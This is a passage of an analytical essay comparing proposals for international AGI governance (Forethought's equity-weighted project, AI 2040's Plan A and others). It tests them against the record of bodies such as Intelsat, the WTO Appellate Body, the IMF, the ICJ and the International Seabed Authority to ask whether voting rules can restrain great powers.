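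The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the last four supply essential parts of the chip industry. China could join later, but the author presumes that the United States wouldn't accept it as a founder.

Votes follow equity, and founders invest in proportion to their shares. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders get 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, including non-members that stay under the training limit. Half of that 10% is divided equally and half by population. Later members and companies can buy the remaining 23%.

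An ordinary decision needs more than half of the votes, so the United States can pass or block one alone. A major decision needs two thirds. The United States can block that alone too, but it needs others to supply nearly 15% of the votes to pass it. If all equity votes, the nine founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need to pass a major decision without anyone else. But if one founder with an average stake of just under 2% withheld its votes, the United States would need votes from outside the group.

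However, companies can buy shares but get no votes, and the project sells the 23% in stages, so much of it will have no owner at the beginning. Both increase the American share of the votes that can be cast.

| Equity that carries votes | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 67% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87% |
| Founders' equity only | 77.6% | 100% |

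In the second and third cases, the United States alone has two thirds of the vote. Under the proposal's summary, it still couldn't make major decisions alone, because six of the nine founders must also agree. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule, so the other members could begin with no power to block the United States on anything, which the author can't have intended.

Suppose the project is training a model in Texas and the other members want to stop. This looks like an ordinary decision, so the United States wins with its 52%. If an American company is training above the limit outside the project, the United States can probably approve that too, because such approvals are not among the listed major decisions. Enforcing the agreement is on that list, but the United States can veto major decisions. The other members' votes could never stop an American run that Washington supported.

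Forethought instead relies on hardware to guard against American defection, in which the United States would help to create AGI and then seize the data centres. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and it would take six of them to unlock the model.

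Cryptographers' standard method for splitting a key among nine founders is to hide it in a polynomial curve of degree five and give each founder one point on the curve. Any six founders can combine their points to recover the key, but five can learn nothing about it. The United States would have 52% of the votes but only one of the nine points, and any four founders could keep the model locked by withholding theirs.

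These locks would make defection slower and riskier, but they have gaps. A model must be unlocked before anyone can use it or train it further, and half of the machines that do so would be on American soil. Soldiers who took over a data centre might be able to disconnect its kill switch. The US government might also refuse the kill switches from the start. The author acknowledges this in a footnote and proposes a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

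Even so, under this design the United States has the votes and its smaller allies have some physical means to stop it. This reverses the arrangement in the book's treaty, where small states have the votes and great powers have the force.

Forethought thinks the United States would accept such limits because it would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and get advanced chips first. The allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment if the United States went ahead alone. This gives them real leverage, but it depends on a few suppliers acting together against their main military protector.

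China has much less reason to cooperate. Even if it bought the whole 23%, it could not block a major decision when all equity votes, and it would be funding a project that its rival controlled. Countries that stay under the limit receive access to models and a share of the profits, while those that exceed it lose all AI-related trade with members. These terms might persuade Brazil, but China has its own models and a growing chip industry, so it could refuse more easily.

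### How the American share of Intelsat fell

The proposal takes its structure from Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which the United States began with a majority but needed some allied votes for important decisions. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how this came about. In the early 1960s the American government wanted a quick success in the space race and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. It negotiated with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and kept the talks out of the UN, partly because it expected developing countries to favour one vote per country. The parties signed an interim agreement in 1964, two years after Congress passed the law that started the process.

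Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, so calls between the mainland and Hawaii raised the American total. New members could take at most 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, so the United States was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Forethought puts the American starting share at 60.1%, but the figure of 61% fits that minimum better, since 83% of 61% is 50.6%.

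In return for initial control, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. When those talks opened in 1969, Kuwait's delegates objected to tying each country's investment, and therefore its votes, to its use of the system. They warned in the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) that fewer than ten countries would control more than two thirds of the shares. The nine founders of the proposed AGI project would likewise hold 67%.

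The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the system. It also gradually took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. By 1996 COMSAT held 19%, still the largest share, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

The United States therefore joined an organisation in which it expected to lose influence, and stayed as its influence declined. This is evidence that a great power may accept an organisation in which it won't always hold a majority. But the Americans expected their lead in satellites to shrink regardless, and they cared most about early choices, such as which type of satellite to build. Forethought acknowledges that if the American lead in AI were growing, the United States might be less willing to give up later influence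 for early control.

The timing in the AGI proposal makes this problem worse. Its interim rules could last until five years after the project creates AGI, or until 2045 if that comes first. By the time the partners renegotiated, the United States might have had a majority say over AGI for five years, and the other partners might have little left to bargain with. Intelsat also never had to order the United States to stop something it badly wanted to do. Members made most early decisions unanimously, so the voting rules were seldom seriously tested.

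The table sets out how each draft would handle the American training run.

| | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Scher and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Five permanent Security Council members and ten elected states | United States and China, who may add others | Every country with more than 1% of the investment |
| Votes | One each; most decisions need a majority | Consensus | By equity, with 52% for the United States; two thirds for major decisions |
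| Vetoes | None on the council; every party can block an amendment | Both members | United States in practice; any four founders on major decisions, but only in the summary |
| Default if members disagree | Limits stay; reported runs below 10^24 may start after 30 days without a reply | Limits stay; monitored runs can't start, but approved runs continue | Outside runs above 10^27 stay banned; the project's own runs continue |
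| Means of enforcement | Sanctions, sabotage or strikes by individual states | The same, with separate American and Chinese verification | Loss of AI trade, kill switches and divided model weights |
| Can the others vote to stop the run? | Yes | No, but China can refuse to let a monitored run start | No |

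## What rules add if seats only mirror power

The three written drafts all provide for votes but disagree about how to allocate them. If votes only have to match bargaining power, a designer could leave them out and let governments bargain over each dispute directly. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, comes closest to doing this. Its authors recommend the plan but don't expect governments to adopt it. They put the odds of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), in which one of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, explains the plan at length.

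### A deal without a voting rule

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop AI systems from rapidly improving themselves, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each declares its large data centres and lets the other inspect them. Companies must publish their research methods, so foreign governments, academics and rival firms can see a dangerous experiment soon after it begins. By the scenario's estimate, the two powers could track down about 98.5% of existing AI chips.

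Under the deal proposed in Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), which answers a critic's charge of central planning, says the deal would create no world regulator, although American and Chinese regulators would coordinate to ban the most dangerous kinds of research.

The role of other states is less clear. The scenario predicts a worldwide ban on any training practice that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". He thinks including them is a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Both descriptions can be right only if the other countries have almost no clout. Nobody in the scenario assigns weights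 or counts votes, so the "majority" is a prediction about how the bargaining will turn out.

A threat called mutually assured compute destruction backs the bargaining. Each power can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. One way to allow this is to design chips that stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. The other is to build the data centres in third countries. In Kokotajlo's example, the United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them with much less risk of a world war than by firing missiles at Virginia. The staff would presumably wreck the chips before losing them. The host countries could also destroy the chips, which would give Mongolia a kind of clout it doesn't have today.

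The threat to destroy new chips is partly a safeguard against a danger that grows the longer the deal lasts. Both countries keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed in 2033, a race to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month. Destroying the new chips would put both sides roughly back where they started.

### The dispute of 2031

The scenario includes one worked example of a disagreement. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let an AI system keep learning from small amounts of data while it works. This would be very valuable, but it would undermine the main safety method of the time, studying a model before release, because the model could pick up new abilities afterwards. It would also help hidden AI projects.

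Because the research is public, experts around the world quickly notice it and begin to argue. Chinese regulators think the work is acceptable, while American regulators and outside risk assessors want a ban. The US President calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and shout. Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too, and the regulators settle the details.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably couldn't credibly threaten to destroy China's data centres over a case like this, since it would lose its own in return. He thought it would instead use tariffs, export controls or other diplomatic pressure, and would destroy the data centres only to prevent something it feared even more. He also thought an experiment was less likely to go ahead the more it frightened a great power.

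A rough condition shows how frightened a government would have to be. Let q be the chance, in American eyes, that a Chinese project ends in catastrophe, H the harm that would follow, and L what the United States loses when China retaliates. If destroying the compute would certainly prevent the catastrophe, the United States should do it when

qH > L

With H at $50 trillion and L at $2 trillion (both invented), the United States would act on any risk above 4%. But Kokotajlo expects L to grow as the economy comes to depend on AI. If L reached $10 trillion, the threshold would rise to 20%, so a 10% risk that would have triggered destruction early in the deal would no longer do so.

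Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. He imagines a new president who favours AI, some real progress on alignment, and American companies that say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts, but not enough to wreck their own economies over them, so the United States calls their bluff. He still prefers this to the present course, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem.

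### The case against bargaining by threat

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the LessWrong critique that complained about the missing procedure, argues more broadly that a contract, treaty or constitution narrows what the parties can bargain over and the means they can use. Before a trade treaty, for instance, a government can answer a tariff with any threat it likes, but afterwards it is supposed to argue about whether the tariff breaks a particular clause. The critique's example is the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, which is a weaker example than it used to be because the system's appeals stage stopped working in 2019.

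On this view, a deal that leaves two presidents to threaten each other lacks the main thing a deal should provide. The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It would also be hard to get governments to accept such a deal, because each would be giving its chief rival the power to cripple its economy and would want to know what happens between the first complaint and the destruction of the data centres.

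There is also little reason to expect a contest of strength to produce wise decisions. If China could withstand American tariffs more easily, it might get its way on continual learning, but that wouldn't show that continual learning is safe. The governments in the scenario make several choices that its authors approve of, such as pausing AI development at about the right time, and the critic couldn't tell whether the authors expected these choices or only hoped for them.

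Kokotajlo shares some of this worry. He most fears that regulators will approve something dangerous because they think it is safe. His remedy is to publish the evidence and let rival companies attack each other's safety claims. That should help governments that want to get the answer right, but it would do less about those that understand the evidence and want something else. In one of the project's role-playing exercises, an American president became a dictator and agreed with Xi to divide the world between them, while Europe and others tried and failed to stop it. A game is weak evidence about real governments, but a rule based on clout would not forbid that outcome.

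The critic goes too far in suggesting that any procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. Both may be unwilling to give other countries a tiebreaking vote, but a rule doesn't need one if it specifies what happens when the two disagree, as the draft by MIRI's researchers does. Both powers might accept such a rule because neither knows which side of the next dispute it will be on. If a Chinese company makes the breakthrough in 2031, an American one might make the next. This argument is weaker if one country expects to make nearly all of the breakthroughs.

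One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would improve on the status quo. The United States and China will disagree about dangerous research anyway, but under the plan they would at least be able to see it. The critic answered that the looseness makes governments less likely to sign. A leader in Beijing or Washington would be trading a vague danger from AI for a definite one from a rival, who might use it in a quarrel unrelated to AI. If losing all the new compute would shrink the American economy by 10% and the Chinese economy by 4%, a Chinese government that cared mainly about its relative position could gain by starting the destruction. It might also worry that an unstable American president would start it for no good reason.

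The critic's best argument is that a dangerous AI project would give no warning as clear as a missile launch. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side knows that the other's radar can detect a launch. With AI, the warning would be a consensus among experts who often disagree. A government waiting for that consensus might never act, and its rival would know this.

Both sides may be right, because the author asks whether the world would be better off with the deal and the critic asks whether anyone would agree to it. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) admits that the group knows much more about AI than about the politics of AI. It suggests research on how to design an American regulator and on how often past agreements have declined, but its long list has no item on how governments should settle disputes with each other.

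### Procedures need an existing bargain

Procedures can't make a state accept a deal it doesn't want. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI 2040 plan treats a shared fear as if it were a bargain. China would like the deal because it offers access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would reject it for the same reasons. If the deal preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman concludes that verification "cannot create a bargaining range" while one side finds the distribution of benefits unacceptable.

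For example, Washington might insist that the deal preserve an American lead of at least eight months, partly as insurance against cheating, while Beijing would tolerate no more than two. Good verification might bring Washington down to six months and Beijing up to four, which would narrow the gap from six months to two but still leave them without a deal. Verification removes only the part of the disagreement that comes from distrust. That would be enough if the two sides had started closer together, but here they still disagree because both want to be ahead.

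An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls a grand bargain to broadly end AI competition between the United States and China "neither realistic nor desirable" and advises Washington to refuse any trade of chips for Chinese safety commitments. But it also finds that China has begun investing more in AI safety, which leaves room for smaller agreements.

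Friedman himself recommends starting small, with limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, notice periods for withdrawal, and third parties to resolve disputes. He notes that even the best monitoring depends on rules about what counts as evidence and how to classify what inspectors find. So *AI 2040* can't avoid procedures altogether. If American inspectors call an experiment continual learning and Chinese inspectors call it routine maintenance, somebody has to decide which it is.

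### Equal votes and unequal results in trade

World trade talks are a good test of whether a procedure restrains the strong, because their formal rule ignores power. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization, decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) examines why the results still favoured the United States and the European Community.

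Steinberg distinguishes law-based from power-based bargaining. In law-based bargaining, states respect each other's right to block, and accept only packages that leave them no worse off. In power-based bargaining, strong states use market size and other pressures from outside the rules. This "invisibly" weights a process in which all members are formally equal, and some can end up worse off. Steinberg found that governments had launched rounds of trade talks through law-based bargaining and closed them through power-based bargaining. The closing stage matters more because it produces the binding law.

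The end of the Uruguay Round in 1994 shows how strong states can get around a veto. Many developing countries disliked parts of the proposed package, especially its patent rules, and would have preferred to keep the old GATT. The United States and the European Community joined the new organisation and withdrew from the old agreement, so a country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. In invented numbers, the old agreement might be worth 50 to a developing country and the new package 35. A veto should let the country refuse and keep its 50. But once the two largest markets leave, the old agreement is worth only 20, so the country signs and ends up 15 worse off than before, even though nobody outvoted it.

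A veto protects a state only as long as the arrangement survives, and a great power may be able to end the arrangement by leaving. This supports the AI Futures Project's suspicion that clout decides hard cases regardless of the rules. But if the equal rule had made no difference, the two strongest members would have had little reason to keep it. Steinberg argues that they kept it for the information it gave them, because weaker members had to explain their objections and strong ones could then draft a package the others would just about accept. The rule also let the members present the outcome as one they had all agreed to.

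### Overriding the rules in an emergency

Votes in the International Monetary Fund follow power only up to a point. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone tries to explain why the United States, which had 17% of the votes, "runs the show", as PONARS Eurasia's summary of his book talk puts it. He argues that the IMF has two sets of rules. Formal rules apply in ordinary times, while informal understandings let the leading state take control when the stakes are high.

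In early 1995, for example, the United States wanted a quick rescue for Mexico, whose currency had collapsed. The IMF approved $17.8 billion, its largest loan up to then, and several European governments abstained to protest how the loan was handled. Researchers broadly agree that countries important to the United States get larger loans on easier terms. They disagree about how much of this comes from informal control and how much from ordinary votes.

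If Stone is right, an AI committee's rules would work for routine permits but fail when the committee ordered a halt, because a halt is the sort of emergency in which a leading state takes over. An AI committee would also have two leading states, whereas the IMF has one, whose occasional interventions the other members can tolerate. If the United States and China both expected to override the committee in a crisis, they would probably do so in opposite directions.

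Stone's account also suggests why such interventions are rare. Other members put up with them because they want the leading state to take part, and the leading state holds back because it benefits from an organisation that others trust. Stone points out that the American constitution makes it hard for the United States to respond to foreign financial crises as quickly, or with as much money, as the IMF can. An AI committee would need to offer each great power something just as hard to get alone, most obviously reliable inspections inside its rival's data centres.

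### Why a leader might accept limits

The political scientist John Ikenberry gives a more hopeful account in *After Victory* (2001), which compares the settlements after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that wins such a war is unusually strong for a while. It can dominate the others, withdraw, or accept limits on its power in return for their lasting cooperation. Weaker states prefer the third option because they fear the winner will bully or abandon them. The winner gets obedience without having to force it each time, and rules that may keep serving its interests after its lead has shrunk.

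A leading power can gain by accepting limits if it expects its lead to fade. Suppose domination brings it 10 a year for five years, until others catch up, and 2 a year for the next fifteen, for a total of 80. Accepting limits and gaining 7 a year throughout would bring 140. But if its lead lasted all twenty years, domination would bring 200. The United States accepted a shrinking share of Intelsat partly because it expected its lead in satellites to fade. In AI, an American government that thinks China is catching up will have much more reason to accept limits than one that thinks the next model will put China permanently behind.

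Ikenberry's cases fit AI imperfectly. He describes a clear winner and its weaker partners, whereas the United States and China are rivals whose contest isn't over. He also argues that democracies make more credible promises because outsiders can see how they reach decisions, which helps China less. The limits the United States accepted after 1945 were also fairly loose, since it kept a veto in both the Security Council and the IMF. He explains why a great power might accept a procedure that constrains it somewhat, but he doesn't show that one would accept orders to stop something it considered vital.

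### The same dispute with a procedure

A modest procedure could have changed the dispute of 2031. Under it, either power can object to a training method, and the objection suspends work on that method for 60 days. During that time, American and Chinese experts publish a joint list of what they agree and disagree about. If the governments still disagree then, the method stays off limits for a year, after which either of them can reopen the question. No third country votes, and nobody gains new means of enforcement.

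The delay would be valuable because repeated crises between leaders are dangerous even when each one is unlikely to end badly. If the two powers had five such disputes a year, and each had a 2% chance of ending in the destruction of the data centres, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be 64% (1 − 0.98^50). A procedure that settled four out of five disputes before they reached the leaders would reduce this to 18%. The procedure would help much less if it settled only the easy cases. If the ten remaining disputes each carried a 10% risk, the ten-year chance would be 65%, about the same as without the procedure.

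The procedure would also reveal what each government wants. Publishing research shows China what an American company is doing, but not how strongly the American government would defend it. If each power could make only three objections a year, using one would signal that it was serious. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Busch and Reinhardt's study of more than 600 trade disputes from 1948 to 1999, explains how governments settle in an institution that can't enforce its rulings. A government that has lost a case finds its position harder to defend at home and abroad, so the prospect of a ruling can push governments to settle.

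Sometimes the two powers would both accept any of several answers and just need to pick one. *AI 2040* proposes a limit on the number of robots in each country. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly friendly review on LessWrong, doubts that there is an obvious figure for the two to settle on. A per capita limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on current numbers. A written formula, even an arbitrary one, would give negotiators a focal point, but it would work only if both countries preferred the resulting figure to no limit.

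The default rule would probably matter most. In *AI 2040*, the Chinese company carries on until the United States can make it stop, so the United States has to make the threats. Under the procedure, the work stops until China wins permission to resume. Continual learning might be worth $200 billion to China, while losing its new data centres might cost it $2 trillion, so China could not credibly threaten to start the destruction unless it got permission. The United States would not have to threaten anything. China's remaining option would be to leave the agreement, as the United States and the European Community left the old GATT. The default would hold only while China expected to do worse outside the agreement than under a one-year ban.

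## What happens to bodies that cannot enforce their rulings on great powers

A great power that would do better without an institution can stay in it and ignore a ruling, withhold judges or money the institution needs, or hold out for new rules. The United States has done all three since the 1980s, and China has ignored a ruling. Most of the institutions involved still exist.

### Ignoring a ruling

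Early in 1984 the CIA mined Nicaragua's harbours to help the Contras, rebels fighting the country's left-wing government. *The World Court Decision* (Zamora, 1991), by a member of Nicaragua's legal team, recounts that on 9 April Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. The United States had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1946 and promised six months' notice of any change, but it announced three days before Nicaragua sued that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states. The judges held the United States to the six months' notice. It then withdrew from the case, and in October 1985 it gave notice that it would end its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

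In June 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in a case over its actions in Nicaragua. According to the court's own account, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the United States had to stop its unlawful acts immediately and pay compensation, which the court would set if the two countries couldn't agree on a sum. The court cannot enforce its judgments, but the UN Charter lets the winning state ask the Security Council for help. Eleven members of the Council voted for a resolution calling for compliance, but the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then backed the judgment by 94 votes to 3. That same autumn, Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras.

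Some American conduct came to match the court's orders, but it is hard to credit the court with much of the change. The United States had stopped laying mines by the time the judges told it to, in May 1984, and the Senate had condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12 before the court issued any order. Congress refused a request for more military aid to the rebels in February 1988, but the aid ended mainly because of a regional peace plan and the Iran-Contra scandal, in which American officials had secretly paid the rebels with money from arms sales to Iran. Nicaragua filed its compensation claim in March 1988 and dropped the case in September 1991, after voters had replaced the government that brought it with one that wanted American aid.

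An American judge sat on the ICJ throughout the case and dissented. Having a seat therefore didn't make the United States more willing to obey, although the case for power-weighting relies more on votes and vetoes than on seats.

China also could have chosen an arbitrator in the South China Sea case, which the Philippines brought in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Both countries had joined the convention, but China refused to take part, so the president of another international court chose one of the five arbitrators on its behalf. In July 2016 the tribunal found that China's "nine-dash line", a claim to most of the South China Sea, had no legal basis (Teng-Westergaard, 2026, *Manila Marks a Decade of the South China Sea Ruling*). China neither accepts nor recognises the ruling. *South China Sea Arbitration at 10* (Hong, 2026) calls it "frequently invoked but deeply contested",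 and much of the dispute is over whether China had ever agreed to let a tribunal decide such a question. The United States had raised the same kind of objection in 1984. An AI treaty would need to settle in advance which disputes its committee may decide, though a determined government would probably still find something to contest.

China's partial compliance came through a bargain. In October 2016 the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, set the ruling aside and visited Beijing. China then let Filipino fishermen return to the waters around Scarborough Shoal, as the tribunal had said it should, but kept them out of the lagoon and later tightened access again. *Failing or Incomplete?*, a 2019 study by an American think tank's Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, found China in compliance with two of the ruling's 11 parts.

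Fulcrum's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* accepts that China plainly did not comply, but argues that the ruling has made the law of the sea the main framework for disputes in the region. Indonesia, for instance, cited the ruling in a 2020 letter to the UN rejecting China's nine-dash line, and New Zealand and 13 other countries issued a joint statement supporting the ruling in July 2026. Fulcrum's more cautious *Still Legally Relevant* finds a subtle shift in how states in the region behave, but also more incidents at sea and more use of force by both China and the Philippines.

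The ruling harmed China's reputation somewhat but hardly increased its expected punishment. A slow loss of reputation might still matter in a territorial dispute that lasts for generations, but it would be much less useful against a training run, which could finish in a few months.

### Starving a court of judges

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body was harder to ignore. From 1995 it heard appeals in trade disputes, and its rulings took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. If the loser didn't comply, the winner could get permission to raise its tariffs enough to match the damage.

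Seven judges served on the WTO's Appellate Body, and three of them heard each appeal. A partly random rotation chose the three, giving each judge an equal chance to serve, even in cases involving their own country. A government therefore couldn't pick the judges for its own case, but it could block a judge's appointment, because every WTO member had to agree to it.

Governments usually complied with WTO rulings in the end. In *The WTO Dispute Settlement System* (2005), William Davey, a former head of the WTO's legal affairs division, put the rate of successful implementation at 83% for the system's first ten years. That figure covers only disputes that reached a ruling, and it doesn't measure how quickly governments complied. The losing government got a grace period, often of about a year, and didn't have to compensate anyone for the harm done in the meantime. That delay is tolerable for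 tariffs, which a government can remove at any time, but an AI developer would have finished its model by then.

Compliance also depended on which country had won the case. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, the European Union prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports, and Bush withdrew the tariffs within a month. The Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda also won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 WTO arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by $21 million a year, about a hundredth of the European figure, and the United States kept its restrictions.

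American governments of both parties complained that the judges on the WTO's Appellate Body were inventing obligations. They particularly disliked a series of rulings against "zeroing", an American method of calculating duties on unfairly cheap imports that made them higher. The Obama administration blocked one judge's reappointment in 2016, and the first Trump administration then blocked every appointment. By December 2019 the court had fewer than the three judges it needed to hear a case. Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* points out that the Biden administration did not lift the block.

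On 23 June 2026 the United States blocked, for the 98th time, a request from 130 members to fill the vacancies on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body (Kanth, 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*). A government that loses a case can now appeal to a court with no judges, which stops the ruling from taking effect. Governments had appealed 32 rulings this way by April 2025, 11 of them in complaints against the United States, according to the Wikipedia article *Appellate Body*. In February 2026 the United States again appealed this way after losing a case about its clean energy tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

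The United States has nevertheless stayed in the WTO and takes part in its routine business. The U.S. Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) records U.S. support for a decision that gave two governments more time to settle a dispute.

In March 2020 the European Union and 15 other WTO members agreed on a substitute for the Appellate Body, promising to take appeals to arbitrators and accept the result. Okim and Akpamgbo (2025), in *The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*, ask whether this is the Appellate Body's next stage or only a stopgap. The arrangement copies much of the old procedure, with a standing pool of ten arbitrators and three chosen by rotation for each case. By mid-2025 its members, now including the United Kingdom, accounted for more than half of world trade. In July 2025 the arbitrators ruled largely in favour of the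 European Union in a case about Chinese court orders in patent disputes. The arrangement can't bind the United States, but China, a member from the start, has agreed to accept its rulings.

The United States disabled the Appellate Body because its rulings had consequences, and would have had less reason to disable a weaker court. The random rotation protected each case from interference as intended, but the rule for appointments gave every member a veto over the court's survival. An AI committee with strong powers would have the same weakness if its staff or budget needed every member's approval. Its designers could let officials stay in office until members agree on successors, a rule that would have kept the Appellate Body open. A great power might then refuse to join, or leave later, but it would have to do so openly.

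### Rewriting the rules to attract a member

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, faced a crisis before it opened. President Reagan refused to sign the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, largely because of its mining rules. He objected that the United States had no assured place on the Authority's Council, that mining companies would have to share their technology, and that a later conference could change the rules without American consent.

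In 1994 negotiators dealt with nearly all of these objections. They added the blocking chambers and the guaranteed American seat, and dropped the duty to share technology and the conference that could have changed the rules. They also gave the five largest contributors seats on a finance committee that decides by consensus.

The redesign worked with most other major states, and Germany, Japan, France, China, Russia and the United Kingdom had all joined by the end of 1997. President Clinton sent the convention to the US Senate in October 1994, and the Foreign Relations Committee approved it in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012, 34 senators said they would oppose it, just enough to block it. Many of them objected to giving an international body any authority over American companies or a share of their revenue.

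The United States instead attended as an observer and kept its own licensing system under a 1980 law, as the law firm Gibson Dunn's *US Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule* (2026) explains. For decades this made little difference because nobody was ready to mine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for companies that want to mine the international seabed. In July the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) proposed new rules in direct response to the order, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* dates the final version to 21 January 2026. A company can now apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together.

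The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, did so that month for an area of 65,000 square kilometres, about the size of Latvia, according to a briefing by Greenpeace (2026), which opposes the plan. NOAA later certified the exploration application, its first such decision since Trump took office. Conservation groups sued on 30 September (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on both the licence and the permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The administration also awarded exploration leases in November (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026), but these cover 31.5 million acres of American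 federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

The Authority can do little to the United States, but it has more leverage over companies that also want its contracts. Greenpeace notes that in July 2025 the Authority's Council asked a commission of experts to report on the outcome of an inquiry and recommend a response. Subsidiaries of The Metals Company hold exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The company also depends on a Swiss firm for its mining ship and has planned to process the minerals in Japan. Switzerland and Japan are both members of the Authority, and if they refused to help, American permits would be worth much less. That would be the same kind of leverage over suppliers that the Netherlands has over AI chips, and it would depend little on the Authority's voting rules.

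The International Seabed Authority is a difficult case for the argument that seats and votes must follow power. Thirty-two years after it was redesigned to give powerful states more say, the United States is preparing to license companies to mine the deep seabed, which the Authority exists to regulate. Still, giving those states more say may have been necessary to bring in Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

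### Leaving

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. They included the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United States had already announced that it would leave the World Health Organization and UNESCO. It left the World Health Organization on 22 January and is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

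For comparison, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, count 12 American withdrawals between 1919 and 2011. Many of the 66 are offices, programmes or forums that would not count as organisations in their data, but the United States has still never left so many bodies at once.

Few of these bodies had tried to make the United States do anything burdensome, but a great power can still leave a body that has no power over it. The WHO, for example, can recommend health measures and ask for information, but it can't punish a government that refuses. Trump's main complaints about the WHO were its handling of COVID-19, Chinese influence and the size of the American contribution.

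The WHO survived but shrank. It had relied on the United States as its largest contributor, and in May 2025 its members approved a two-year budget of $4.2 billion, 21% less than originally planned. In late 2025 it expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. The remaining members also agreed to raise their fees by 20% and adopted a pandemic treaty with no votes against. Some of them might have been more reluctant if the United States had still been paying or negotiating.

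The UN Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in the 1990s, and it cut its staff and reorganised. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that Germany and the United Kingdom stayed because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland offered extra money. The United States didn't return, although about 40% of withdrawals across all countries end with the state rejoining. The United States has left UNESCO twice before and rejoined both times.

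Money matters less to a body whose purpose is to restrain its members. The International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling from 1986. After years of trying to get the ban lifted, Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting. The ban no longer covers one of the few countries that want to hunt whales for profit, though the remaining members may find it easier to agree. Japan also limited its hunt to its own waters and ended its Antarctic programme, so the Commission's pressure probably had some effect.

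If an AI committee survived an American exit in the same way, its inspectors and rules would still cover about a quarter of the world's counted compute, based on 2025 figures. Even that coverage might not last long, since China would probably resume training too.

### A ban without the states it targets

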